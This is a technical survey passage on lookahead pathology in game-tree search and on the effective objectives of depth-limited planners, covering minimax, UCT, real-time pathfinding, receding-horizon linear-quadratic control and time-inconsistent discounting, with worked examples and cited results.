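Around 1980, Don Beal and Dana Nau independently found game trees in which minimax chooses worse moves the deeper it searches, unless it searches almost to the end of the game. Programmers had come to expect deeper search to help in any game, as it had in chess. Researchers call this effect lookahead pathology. Small random errors at the leaves are enough to cause it, because taking maxima and minima can amplify them on the way up the tree. It doesn't require a threat just past the search depth or an opponent who exploits the evaluation.

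### How errors grow on the way up

Suppose every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Suppose also that the values of the two resulting positions are independent. If a fraction $w$ of positions is won at one ply, a position one ply earlier is lost with probability $w^2$, so the fraction stays the same from ply to ply if

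$$w = 1 - w^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w = \frac{\sqrt{5}-1}{2} \approx 0.618 .$$

With any other fraction at the bottom of a deep tree, the same player wins almost every game.

Now let $p$ be the chance that the search misjudges a won position and $q$ the chance that it misjudges a lost one, both small. One ply higher, the chances are different:

- A lost position has two won positions below it. Misjudging either one makes the lost position look won, so the chance of error is about $2p$.
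- A won position has exactly one lost position below it 76.4% of the time, and misjudging that one makes the won position look lost. In the remaining cases it has two, and the search would have to misjudge both. The chance of error is therefore about $0.764q$.

Every two plies, each error rate goes through both steps and grows by a factor of $2 \times 0.764 \approx 1.53$, so an error rate of 1% at the leaves becomes about 8% after ten plies. The exact figures are slightly lower because the approximation ignores cases with several errors.

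| Plies between the position and the leaves | Won positions misjudged | Lost positions misjudged | Wrong choices when one move wins and the other loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 41% | 23% | 32% |

The last column is about choosing a move, and for that column the plies in the first column are counted from the two positions that the program compares. The program picks the losing move if it misjudges both positions, and half the time if it misjudges only one, because the scores then tie. It therefore picks the losing move with probability $(p+q)/2$, so in this model the choices get worse along with the values.

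The error grows faster when there are more moves to choose from. With $b$ moves per position, it grows by a factor of about $(b(1-w)/w)^2$ every two plies, where $w$ now solves $w = 1 - w^b$. The factor is 2.6 for five moves per position and 6.9 for thirty, which is Shannon's figure for the number of moves in a chess position. If chess had this structure, searching one move and one reply deeper would multiply a small error rate by almost seven.

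### Splitting a board of ones and zeros

Judea Pearl invented a game with this structure to study how efficiently programs search. The players start with a board of random ones and zeros. The first player cuts it in half vertically and throws one half away, the second cuts the rest horizontally and does the same, and they continue until one square is left. Whoever moved last wins if that square is a one and loses if it is a zero. The game is fair if about 38.2% of the squares are ones.

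Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often a program that scores boards by counting the ones would choose correctly in positions where one move wins and the other loses. He also simulated a second game with the same moves but a different board. Each branch of the tree is randomly worth +1 or −1, and a square contains a one if the branches leading to it add up to more than zero. Squares that share most of their branches therefore tend to have the same value.

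| Search depth, with 14 moves left | Correct choices, independent squares | Correct choices, related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

With independent squares, a program that searches 12 plies ahead does no better than chance. At 13 plies it always chooses correctly, because only one move remains at the leaves and the count of ones then identifies the winner.

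A one-ply search that uses this evaluation is right 85% of the time with five moves left, so the evaluation isn't unusually bad. It also becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. Deeper searches get better leaf scores because they evaluate smaller boards, but the scores don't improve fast enough to offset the errors that minimax adds.

According to Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Pearl showed that for one class of games the evaluation's error must fall by more than half with each additional ply to keep deeper search from making decisions worse. In the small model above, a fall of only 19% per ply is enough with two moves per position, but with eleven moves the error has to fall by about half.

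Nau also proved that pathology occurs in any tree with enough moves per position if the evaluation can give any position its top score and whether it does so depends only weakly on the other scores at the same ply. Deeper search in such a tree makes it increasingly likely that every move gets the same top score, which leaves the choice to chance. His board-splitting games don't meet all the conditions of the theorem, but their results matched its prediction. With seven moves left, searching five plies deep instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 76% to 81% when there were two options per move, but lowered it from 59% to 54% when there were five.

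### Why chess programs gained from depth

Beal had hoped to show that backing up scores makes them more reliable, but he found the reverse and called the result "disappointing", as quoted by Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko. Two years later, Beal and, separately, Bratko and Gams proposed that real games avoid the problem because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Nau's game with related squares supports this explanation. A chess player who is a rook up is usually still a rook up after any sensible move, whereas in the independent game a position's value gives no information about the value of the position next to it.

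Similar values help partly because a search can misjudge a position's value and still choose the right move. Beal was concerned with the value, while Nau, as the Chessprogramming wiki notes, was mainly concerned with the decision. Suppose White has one move worth 1 and another worth 0, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A one-ply search picks the better move about 76% of the time. Now suppose Black has ten replies to each move, none of which changes its value. A two-ply search takes the lowest of ten scores for each move, which is usually too low. But the bias is the same for both moves, so it cancels when they are compared, and the lowest of ten scores varies less than a single score. The two-ply search therefore picks the better move about 89% of the time, even though its values are less accurate.

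Another explanation, from Pearl, is that early endings prevent the pathology. It disappeared when he let games end at random points throughout the tree. Many chess games end early in checkmate, and a deeper search reaches more of these endings, where it has exact values instead of estimates.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013), a workshop paper first presented in 1985, tested this on the board-splitting game. The game never ends early, but some boards are clearly decided. For example, if a whole row contains ones, the horizontal splitter can keep that row to the end and win. Abramson compared the plain count of ones with an evaluation that also recognized such rows, along with certain diagonals and columns of zeros. For each size of game, a player that looked ahead by varying amounts faced one that saw only the next move on 100 random boards. The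 improved evaluation eliminated the pathology in every game where the plain count had produced it.

This works because the patterns are much more common on small boards. With 38.2% ones, an 8×8 board has a full row of ones about 0.4% of the time, a 4×4 board 8% of the time and a 2×2 board 27% of the time. The result supports Pearl's explanation. It also fits a broader one, because recognizing these patterns makes the evaluation more accurate near the end of the game.

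In *Why Minimax Works* (2005), Luštrek, Gams and Bratko argued for that broader explanation. They held that a lower probability of error in deeper searches is enough to remove pathology, without similar neighbours or any other special property of the tree. Luštrek had earlier replaced wins and losses with real numbers in *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004), and the model was usually free of pathology. Real numbers are closer to how chess programs score positions, and they make ties rare. But on Nau's independent boards, leaf scores became more accurate with depth and the choices still got worse. The improvement in accuracy has to be large enough to outweigh the growth of errors, and similar neighbours reduce the amount needed.

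Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought these explanations together by varying three properties of artificial games:

- the number of moves per position
- local similarity, meaning how closely the values of nearby positions agree
- granularity, the number of different scores that the evaluation can give

Pathology was worst with many moves, low similarity and few distinct scores. The researchers then studied two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah (a board game in which players capture stones) and the 8-puzzle, where one player slides numbered tiles into order. In all three games, they found positions where looking further ahead led to worse choices. A chess program can benefit from depth on average and still do worse in some endgames, so these results don't mean that chess programs should search less in general.

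### Passing up probabilities instead of minima

If taking minima and maxima causes the errors to grow, another way of combining scores might prevent it. Pearl suggested treating the scores as independent probabilities of winning. If a player has two moves with chances $x$ and $y$, the position is then worth

$$1 - (1-x)(1-y).$$

Under this product rule, a position with two moves worth 0.6 each scores 0.84, and a position with one move worth 0.7 and another worth 0.1 scores 0.73. Minimax would rank the second position higher because it counts only the best move. The product rule also counts the alternative, in case the best move's score is wrong.

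Nau found that the product rule removed pathology from the board-splitting game and chose correctly more often than minimax, but it won only slightly more often in a tournament of 3,200 games. In *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, another paper from 1985, Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013) suggested why neither rule is ideal. Minimax is the best way to combine scores if the program will never revise them. The product rule is best if the scores are accurate probabilities and neither player makes a mistake after the first move. A real program falls between these two cases because it replans after every move with somewhat better scores. They therefore tried an intermediate rule on 1,600 boards. Each pair of programs played every board twice, swapping who moved first. When the intermediate rule played minimax at a search depth of eight, it won 77% of the boards on which one program won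 both games.

The advantage doesn't hold in every game. Nau, Purdom and Tzeng mention a student's finding that minimax did much better in Othello. The alternatives to minimax also can't use alpha-beta pruning, because every leaf affects the result, so a program that uses one can't search nearly as deep in the same time.

A result from the game kalah seems to conflict with Pearl's explanation. In *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, Chi and Nau (2013) compared the normal game, which ends when one player has no move, with a version in which that player passes instead. The product rule beat minimax at four of the six search depths in the normal game, but minimax won at five of the six in the version without early endings. If early endings make minimax reliable, removing them should have hurt it. However, the experiment compared the two rules at the same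 depth, so it doesn't show that minimax got worse with depth in either version. The boards also had only three holes per side.

### Finding a path in stages

Characters in computer games often have only a few milliseconds to plan a route. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied a method in which a character searches up to $d$ steps in every direction and estimates the remaining distance as if there were no walls. It then walks to the most promising square at the edge of its search and searches again. Each search can raise the distance estimate stored for the square where the search began, so a character that gets stuck eventually finds its way around the obstacle.

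Luštrek and Bulitko ran this method on 1,000 problems from the maps of a commercial game, with depths from 1 to 10. In 92.8% of the problems, at least one of the nine increases in depth made the route longer. That criterion is easy to meet, and most problems had two or three harmful increases. But small random differences don't explain all of them. In an earlier study, *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, when the two researchers counted an increase in depth as harmful only if it raised the share of wrong moves by more than 9%, the proportion of affected problems fell only from 61.5% to 57.7%.

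Most of the harm came from how the character used its searches, not from the maps. When Luštrek and Bulitko placed the character on individual squares and checked only its next move, searching one step deeper turned a correct move into a wrong one on only 3.9% of squares. On a full route, a character with a search depth of ten walks up to ten steps before it searches again, so it acts on old information for longer than one with a depth of two. When the character searched after every step, the share of problems with a harmful increase in depth fell from 92.8% to 39.8%. The routes were also 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above one, although the character had to examine up to 4.5 times as many squares per problem.

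Frequent replanning made the losses worse in the chess example of delaying moves, but it helps here because a new search can reveal a wall to the character that wasn't accounted for in the old plan.

The stored estimates also favoured shallow searches. A character with a small search depth gets stuck more often, returns to the same squares and benefits more from the corrections it has stored there. Another cause was a form of the optimizer's curse. The estimates ignore walls, so they are never too long, and a wider search is more likely to pick a square whose estimate is far too short. Replacing them with estimates that were equally wrong in the other direction lowered the share of affected problems only to 86.2%, and the number with four or more harmful increases went up. But the routes became nearly optimal, so a count of harmful increases says little about how good the routes are. (A designer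 couldn't use these estimates in practice, because constructing them required knowing the true distances.)

### More iterations in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search averages scores instead of taking minima and maxima, so it might seem safe from this problem. Its best-known version, UCT, descends the tree by choosing at each position the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{Q} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_a}},$$

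where $\bar{Q}$ is the move's average score so far for the player to move, $n$ is the number of visits to the position and $n_a$ the number of visits to the position after the move. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and a larger constant $c$ makes it explore more evenly. Researchers call each descent an iteration. Earlier theory guarantees that UCT finds the best move eventually, but its choices can get worse before they get better.

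In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022; shorter version at a planning conference in 2024) tested this on artificial games in which they could vary how easy it is to lose a won position. In a won position, one randomly chosen move always keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, every move keeps the win, and at 1, only one does.

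A critical rate of 1 is hard for UCT even if the evaluation is perfect. Suppose each position has two moves, and White has one winning move and one losing move. Immediately after the move, the position is either won or lost for White. One ply further, all positions after the winning move are won for White, compared with half of those after the losing move. This gap in the share of won positions halves with every ply, while the number of positions doubles. If the search spreads evenly over the position after each move and the three plies below it, the average scores differ by 27 percentage points. With ten plies, they differ by only about half a point.

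That small gap would still favour the winning move if the search always completed one ply before starting the next. But the last ply is usually incomplete, and the positions the search happens to have added there can shift the averages by about as much as the gap at ten plies, and by far more in deeper trees. Minimax would choose the winning move here, because with exact values it needs to search only one ply.

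Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT can behave pathologically with a perfect evaluation and a critical rate of 1. The proof makes the search spread evenly by setting $c$ to at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for $N$ iterations. For 10,000 iterations, that is about 233,000, while programmers commonly use values near 1. With ordinary values, UCT spends most of its visits on the moves that look best, so its averages are closer to the minimax value.

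The experiments are more relevant to normal use. Nguyen and Ramanujan gave UCT imperfect scores drawn from the distribution of Stockfish's evaluations in won and lost chess positions. For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games up to 50 plies long and compared how often UCT chose a winning first move with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations.

| Critical rate | Result of giving UCT more iterations |
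|---|---|
| 1 | Worse choices in every combination of settings |
| 0.9 | Worse choices mainly with many moves per position and a large $c$ |
| 0.5 | Almost no pathology |

At a critical rate of 1, the problem persisted in games of 200 and 2,000 plies and with scores based on an Othello program. Ordinary alpha-beta search also got worse with depth in these games, mostly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. But in Pearl's board-splitting game, UCT showed little or no pathology. Those boards had to be small enough to fit in memory, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

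To test whether mistakes change the result this often in real games, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions 10 and 36 plies into the game, about 20,000 for each combination of depth and sampling method. They treated the sign of Stockfish's score after a 20-ply search as the true result and measured each position's critical rate, the fraction of moves other than the best one that changed that result. The critical rate was above 0.9 in about 40–50% of positions. By ply 36, it was either below 0.1 or above 0.9 in most positions.

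These figures probably overstate how often a chess move turns a win into a loss. The method doesn't allow for draws, so it counts a change in score from +0.1 to −0.1 as a win becoming a loss. Many positions early in the game are nearly level, and most moves there may change the sign without changing the result. The artificial games also keep the critical rate constant and sample each position's score independently once its result is known, whereas the errors in neighbouring chess positions are often related.

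The researchers saw no sign of this problem in the adversarial experiments with KataGo, but they didn't choose those positions to have a high critical rate. Nguyen and Ramanujan left tests in real games to later work, and they advise anyone who uses UCT to measure its performance at several budgets before giving it more time.

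## Which objective a truncated planner is maximizing

A planner's effective objective is the one that a planner without limits would need to make the same moves. Searching deeper changes a planner's moves, so it usually changes this objective too. For a chess program, the objective is hard to state more precisely than "win material soon", but for some simpler planners a few lines of algebra give it exactly.

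### Turning leaf scores into rewards

The proof by Sorg and colleagues that rewards along the way can replace a leaf score takes only a few lines. Suppose a planner looks $H$ steps ahead from state $s_0$ and discounts each further step by $\gamma$. With the designer's reward $R_O$ and a leaf score $L$, a line is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma^H L(s_H).$$

Now remove the leaf score and instead add a payment of $\gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over the whole line, the payments add up to

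$$[\gamma L(s_1) - L(s_0)] + [\gamma^2 L(s_2) - \gamma L(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^H L(s_H) - \gamma^{H-1}L(s_{H-1})] = \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0).$$

Each line is therefore worth what it was worth before, minus the same $L(s_0)$, and the planner ranks the lines in the same order.

For a planner with no depth limit, the remaining leaf term also disappears, because $\gamma^H L(s_H)$ shrinks to zero as $H$ grows if $\gamma$ is below 1 and $L$ is bounded. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the leaf score keeps 92% of its weight after 8 steps, but only 0.7% after 500. In the limit, the added rewards lower the value of every line by the same $L(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the same.

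Suppose a robot can take a prize worth 1 that is one step to its left, or a prize worth 10 that is six steps to its right. Either prize ends the run, and there is no discounting. A robot that looks two steps ahead and has no leaf score takes the small prize. Now let the leaf score be 10 minus the number of steps to the large prize, or 0 once the run has ended. Two steps to the right lead to a leaf worth 6, so the robot goes right.

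The equivalent added rewards are +1 for each of the first five steps to the right, −9 for the sixth, which ends the run with the large prize, and −4 for ending the run with the small prize. For a robot that searches all the way to the large prize, these add up to −4 in either direction. Its totals are 6 for going right and −3 for going left, compared with 10 and 1 without the added rewards, so going right is better by 9 with or without them.

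The leaf score therefore changes the limited robot's moves, even though the equivalent rewards don't change an unlimited robot's moves. An effective objective must also depend on search depth to reproduce a limited planner's bad moves.

### A planner with a calculable objective

In linear-quadratic control, a single number can describe the effect of search depth. Suppose a controller has to keep a quantity $x$ near zero, such as the gap between a room's temperature and its target. On each step it makes a correction $u$, so the next value is $x' = x + u$, and it incurs a penalty of $x^2 + u^2$. It plans the corrections that minimize its total penalty over $N$ steps, without scoring the leaves, then makes the first correction and plans again.

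Let $P_k x^2$ be the lowest possible cost over $k$ steps, with $P_0 = 0$. If $k+1$ steps remain, the controller minimizes

$$x^2 + u^2 + P_k (x+u)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives the best correction, and substituting it back gives the new cost:

$$u = -\frac{P_k}{1+P_k}\,x, \qquad P_{k+1} = 1 + \frac{P_k}{1+P_k}.$$

The values of $P$ are 0, 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching 1.618. Engineers call the rule that generates them a Riccati recursion. Lall derives the version for systems with many variables in *Infinite horizon linear quadratic regulator*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. The $N$-step controller always uses $P_{N-1}$ because it has $N-1$ steps left after its first correction.

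Now take an unlimited planner with a different cost, $q x^2 + u^2$. It always has the same infinite future ahead of it, so its $P$ doesn't change from step to step and satisfies

$$P = q + \frac{P}{1+P}.$$

It uses the same formula for its corrections, so it acts exactly like the $N$-step controller if its $P$ equals $P_{N-1}$. Solving for the weight gives

$$q = P_{N-1} - \frac{P_{N-1}}{1+P_{N-1}} = 1 + P_{N-1} - P_N .$$

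| Steps planned | Share of the gap removed on each step | Implied weight on $x^2$ | Extra long-run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | grows without limit |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 0.985 | 0.001% |
| Unlimited | 61.8% | 1 | 0% |

The one-step controller never makes a correction, because the correction is penalized immediately and its benefit arrives only on the next step, which the controller doesn't consider. It behaves like an unlimited planner that puts no weight on the temperature. The two-step controller behaves as if the temperature gap mattered half as much as its code specifies.

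The last column shows how every controller performs on the original cost. The two-step controller's implied weight is wrong by half, but its long-run cost is only 3% above the minimum. A planner's effective objective can therefore differ a lot from the coded one while the planner still performs well on the coded one.

Without a leaf score, each additional step can only add to the cost, so $P_N$ is at least $P_{N-1}$ and the implied weight is never above 1. A leaf score can raise the weight above 1. If the controller scores its leaves at $10x^2$, the recursion starts from $P_0 = 10$, and the implied weights for one, two and three steps are 9.09, 1.25 and 1.03. The one-step controller then removes 91% of the gap at once, as if the gap mattered nine times as much. If the leaf score equals the true long-run cost, $1.618x^2$, the implied weight is 1 at every depth.

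### Where the rule comes from and where it fails

In *Adaptive Optimal Control: The Thinking Man's GPC*, Bitmead, Gevers and Wertz (1990) give the general rule, in which matrices replace the single numbers. They credit the main results to Marie-Antoinette Poubelle, who called the rewritten recursion the "Fake Algebraic Riccati Equation" because it has the form of the equation for an unlimited planner. She had worked on the method with Bitmead and Gevers in *Fake algebraic Riccati techniques and stability* (1988).

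These engineers were interested in stability, not in which objective a controller was really maximizing. A controller that replans over a short window may let small errors grow until the system is out of control. Engineers already knew conditions under which a planner with an unlimited horizon prevents this. If a short-window controller acts exactly like an unlimited-horizon planner that meets those conditions, it must be stable too.

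The main conditions are that no deviation has a negative weight and that the cost reflects any deviation that wouldn't die out without corrections. The one-step controller fails because its implied weight is zero. In the room example, the gap stays constant. Lall uses $x' = 2x + u$ to illustrate an unlimited planner with no weight on $x$. The best correction is again zero, so $x$ doubles on every step. A one-step controller with no leaf score does the same thing even if its code gives $x^2$ full weight.

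Putting more weight on the leaf score isn't a reliable remedy. In one example from Bitmead and colleagues, the correction changes one variable immediately, and that variable affects a second one a step later. Without correction, the second variable grows about tenfold per step. A one-step controller can't account for the delayed effect of its correction, so the second variable grows out of control even if the leaf score gives it an enormous weight.

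The rule can also produce weights that don't describe the controller's behaviour. In another of their examples, the two variables follow

$$x_1' = 2x_2 + u, \qquad x_2' = 2x_1,$$

and a one-step controller scores its leaves at $16x_1^2 + 16x_2^2$. It brings both variables to zero, but the implied weights are −48 on $x_1^2$ and about 12.2 on $x_2^2$. An unlimited planner with these weights would gain by letting the system run away. If both variables start at 1 and it never makes a correction, they double on every step, and the costs are about −36, −143, −572 and so on. This planner would act very differently from the controller whose objective it is supposed to explain. Bitmead and colleagues use the example to show that a controller can be stable even if its implied weights aren't all positive.

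In all these examples, the controller has a perfect model of the system. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023) studied linear-quadratic replanning with errors in both the model and the leaf score, and derived an upper bound on the resulting loss. In many cases, this bound suggests planning either one step ahead or with no depth limit, depending on how the two errors compare. Presumably one step is better when the leaf score is more reliable than the model, since each further step uses the model again.

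### Changing plans without new information

The two-step controller never completes its plans. If $x = 1$, it plans a correction of −0.5 followed by no correction. On the next step $x$ is 0.5, exactly as predicted, but the controller now plans a correction of −0.25 followed by none. The plan changes because the window has moved forward one step and now includes the benefit of a second correction.

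Economists call such a planner time-inconsistent, but its moves can still fit a fixed objective. For example, a planner with no depth limit and a weight of 0.5 on $x^2$ makes the same corrections as the two-step controller and never changes its plan.

A planner can also take its future changes of plan into account. Chen, Lou and Wang (2026), in *Sub-Infinite Horizon Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems and Delayed Backward Riccati Equations*, give the example of a company that may exist for a very long time but mainly cares about the next five years. They treat the controller at each moment as a player in a game against its future selves. They look for a fixed rule that no single player would want to break if all the others followed it, and prove that this rule approaches the rule of a planner with an unlimited horizon as the planning window gets longer.

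Their systems run in continuous time with random disturbances, but the idea also works for the room. Suppose the two-step controller knows that it will remove the share $K$ of the gap on the next step, instead of wrongly expecting to do nothing. The next step then costs $(1+K^2)$ times the square of the remaining gap, and the best share to remove now is

$$K = \frac{1+K^2}{2+K^2}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad K \approx 0.57 .$$

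This is closer to the ideal 0.618 than the 0.5 in the table, and the extra long-run cost falls from 3% to about 0.5%. The controller has the same horizon as before, but it now predicts its own next move correctly.

### A reward postponed forever

Replanning does almost no harm in the room example, but *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which it leaves a planner with no reward. On each step, the planner can either stop or wait. If it stops on step $n$, it receives $n/(n+1)$ and nothing afterwards, so the reward for stopping is 1/2 on step 1, 2/3 on step 2, and so on.

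A planner that counts only the current step and the next one waits on step 1, because it plans to stop on step 2 for a reward of 2/3. On step 2, it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 on step 3, so it waits again. It does the same on every later step and never receives anything, although it always plans to stop on the next step.

Looking beyond the current step makes this planner worse, even though it knows every reward exactly. If it counts 100 steps, it always plans to stop on the last of them, which is always 99 steps away, so it never stops. If it counts only the current step, it takes the reward of 1/2 immediately.

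Lattimore and Hutter worked out which planners avoid the problem. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that a planner on step $k$ gives to a reward on step $t$. The planner keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k .$$

The relative importance of any two future steps must never change. A moving window breaks this condition. With a window of two steps, the planner on step 1 gives step 2 a weight of 1 and step 3 a weight of 0. On step 2, it gives both a weight of 1, and multiplying 1 and 0 by a single number can't produce 1 and 1.

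A window that ends on a fixed date satisfies the condition. If the planner ignores everything after step 10, it waits until step 10 and receives 10/11. But the designer has to know the date in advance, and the planner has nothing to plan for after it.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is, the only consistent choice is to multiply by the same factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values at step 1 of stopping on steps 1 to 4 are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583. The best plan is therefore to stop on step 3. When the planner gets there, stopping for 0.75 is still better than waiting a step for 0.8, which is worth only $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ after discounting.

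Human preferences often fail this condition. Lattimore and Hutter cite a study in which many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. When the 30 days have passed, they reverse their earlier choice.

Lattimore and Hutter also consider a planner that knows its window will move and treats its later selves as other players, as the company in Chen and colleagues' example could do. In the stopping problem with a two-step window, the players can reach two possible agreements. They can stop on odd steps, so the planner takes 1/2 at once, or on even steps, so it waits once and takes 2/3. The second agreement holds because a player who waited on step 2 would expect the next player to wait too, which would delay the reward until step 4, outside the window. Both agreements avoid endless waiting, but the planner needs a way to choose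 between them. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use consistent weights.

Limiting a consistent planner's horizon does little harm if the horizon is long enough. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss can't exceed a total based on how much the weights change from step to step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the steps after the first 1,000 together have only about 0.004% of the weight. In the stopping problem, even a two-step window is enough if the planner discounts by 0.9. The planner then compares the same pairs of neighbouring steps as the unlimited planner and also stops on step 3.

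Lattimore and Hutter point out that game programs that search to a fixed depth have this same kind of moving window. They think serious cases are rare in practice, presumably because few games reward waiting as their example does, but they offer no measurements. Chess endgames can come fairly close to their example, since a program that scores every won position equally loses nothing by delaying the win another move. Programmers add bonuses for quicker wins, which give the program a reason to stop waiting, much as discounting does here.

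### What the same algebra gives for chess

The calculation for the room can be extended to other planners. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest total, including the leaf score, that a planner can reach in $k$ steps from state $s$. Leaving out discounting, an $N$-step planner chooses the action with the highest value of $R_O + V_{N-1}(s')$, and that highest value is $V_N(s)$. Suppose we add a payment of

$$V_{N-1}(s) - V_N(s)$$

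to the reward in each state $s$. The best action is then worth $V_N(s) + V_{N-1}(s) - V_N(s) = V_{N-1}(s)$. An unlimited planner's values have to fit together in this way, with the value of each state equal to the reward plus the value of the next state. The payment doesn't depend on the action, so the same action is best as before. For the room, this gives the weight $1 + P_{N-1} - P_N$ again.

A truncated planner's values can be consistent with one another and still differ from those an unlimited planner would reach. In the stopping problem with a two-step window, the payments are −1/6 on step 1, −1/12 on step 2, and so on. A planner that waits forever receives a total of −1/2, while one that stops on step 1 receives +1/3. An unlimited planner with these payments would not wait forever, so they don't explain why the two-step planner does. A small reward for waiting would explain it, but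 that reward would be unrelated to the rewards in the problem.

The method works if every line of play ends and the program scores finished games correctly, because one can then calculate the values backwards from the end. For problems without an end, engineers need other conditions. In *Stability margins of nonlinear receding horizon control via inverse optimality*, Magni and Sepulchre (1997) used a nonlinear version of Poubelle's equation to find objectives that several replanning methods optimize, so the idea isn't limited to linear systems.

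Chess games do end. Suppose White searches $D$ plies, with $D$ at least 2, and searches again after each of Black's replies. An unlimited planner would make the same moves, apart from ties, if it received the coded utility at the end of the game and, on each of White's turns, a payment of

$$V_{D-2}(s) - V_D(s).$$

The planner would also have to assume that Black tries to minimize the same total. The adjustment is positive if the position looks better in the shallower search than in the deeper one. If a four-ply search finds that White is about to lose a knight and a two-ply search doesn't, the adjustment is +3, which cancels the loss. If a planner gives up pawns to delay a larger loss, the adjustments offset each lost pawn.

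This objective is exact, but it is no simpler than the program. Calculating a single reward takes two searches with the program's evaluation function, and any change to the evaluation or the depth can change the rewards in every position. The weight of 0.5 for the two-step controller is useful because we can use it to predict the controller's behaviour in every state without running it. Nobody has found a comparably short description of what a depth-limited chess program maximizes.

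Even the long description doesn't fit modern engines very well. They search some lines much further than others, stop when time runs out, and reuse results from earlier turns, so the same position can get different scores in the same game. The description doesn't fit Monte Carlo tree search very well either, because the shape of the tree depends on the scores found so far.

### Choosing a reward to suit the planner

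A designer who can't calculate a planner's effective objective can still try different rewards and keep the one that leads to the best behaviour. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that designers should often do this. They point out that an agent's goal can differ from its designer's, although most researchers make them the same, and that an agent with limited computation may serve its designer better if they differ.

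They tested this on a simulated bird that looks for worms on a 3×3 grid. Walls divide the grid into three corridors, which connect only at the left end. There is always one worm, at the right end of one of the corridors. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at random in one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 whenever the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise.

The bird can see the worm, learns from experience how its moves work, and plans $d$ steps ahead. It may need to plan up to 8 steps ahead to find a sequence of moves that reaches the worm. If the worm is more than $d$ steps away, every sequence scores 0 and the bird moves at random, which is a slow way to get out of a dead end.

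Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a second reward for doing things it hadn't done recently. If it last took an action in the same state $c$ steps ago, it receives

$$1 - \frac{1}{c},$$

which is 0.5 after 2 steps and 0.95 after 20. The bird's total reward is a weighted sum of this and the designer's reward. For every depth from 0 to 9, the researchers looked for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms. They then compared the result with the designer's reward alone in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

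The combined reward helped only at intermediate depths. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so it moves at random whatever its reward. From depth 8 it can always plan a route to the worm, and the designer's reward already leads to the best possible behaviour. In between, the combined reward made the bird search the corridors systematically and perform much better. At some depths, it did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

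In another experiment, the bird could plan without a depth limit but could see the worm only when standing on the same square. It also had no memory of where it had looked. Sorg and colleagues again averaged the results over 200,000 steps and 200 trials.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Plans with the designer's reward | 0.009 |
| Plans with the best combined reward | 74.5 |
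| Keeps track of where the worm could be, without limits on planning | 115.3 |

With the designer's reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than it would have found by moving at random. With the best combined reward, it ate about 65% as many worms as the unlimited bird. That reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

The depth experiment doesn't prove that the reward was the right thing to change. In their later paper, Sorg and colleagues show that if a planner's only limitation is its depth, the true value $V^*$ is a perfect leaf score, and no change to the rewards can improve on it. The bird's designer could probably have achieved the same improvement by scoring leaves on their distance to the worm. Rewarding novelty has the advantage that the designer doesn't need to know where the food is or how the corridors connect.

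Changing the rewards can help more than adding a leaf score when a planner makes errors before it reaches the leaves. Two lines that pass through different states can collect different rewards, but they get the same leaf score if they end in the same state. Planners that estimate values from random samples make errors inside the tree because taking the maximum of noisy estimates overrates moves. UCT makes them because it averages in the results of poor moves from early in its search. Sorg and colleagues report that the best rewards outperformed the best leaf scores for planners with such errors.

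Finding these rewards takes many simulated runs, and each reward suits only the planner it was tuned for. In the depth experiment, the researchers chose new weights for every depth, so they didn't test what happens when a designer improves the planner and keeps the old reward. An unlimited planner with a high weight on novelty has an incentive to detour through squares it hasn't visited recently, even when the worm is in view and the planner has computed the shortest route.

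## Reading the goal from the moves or from the program

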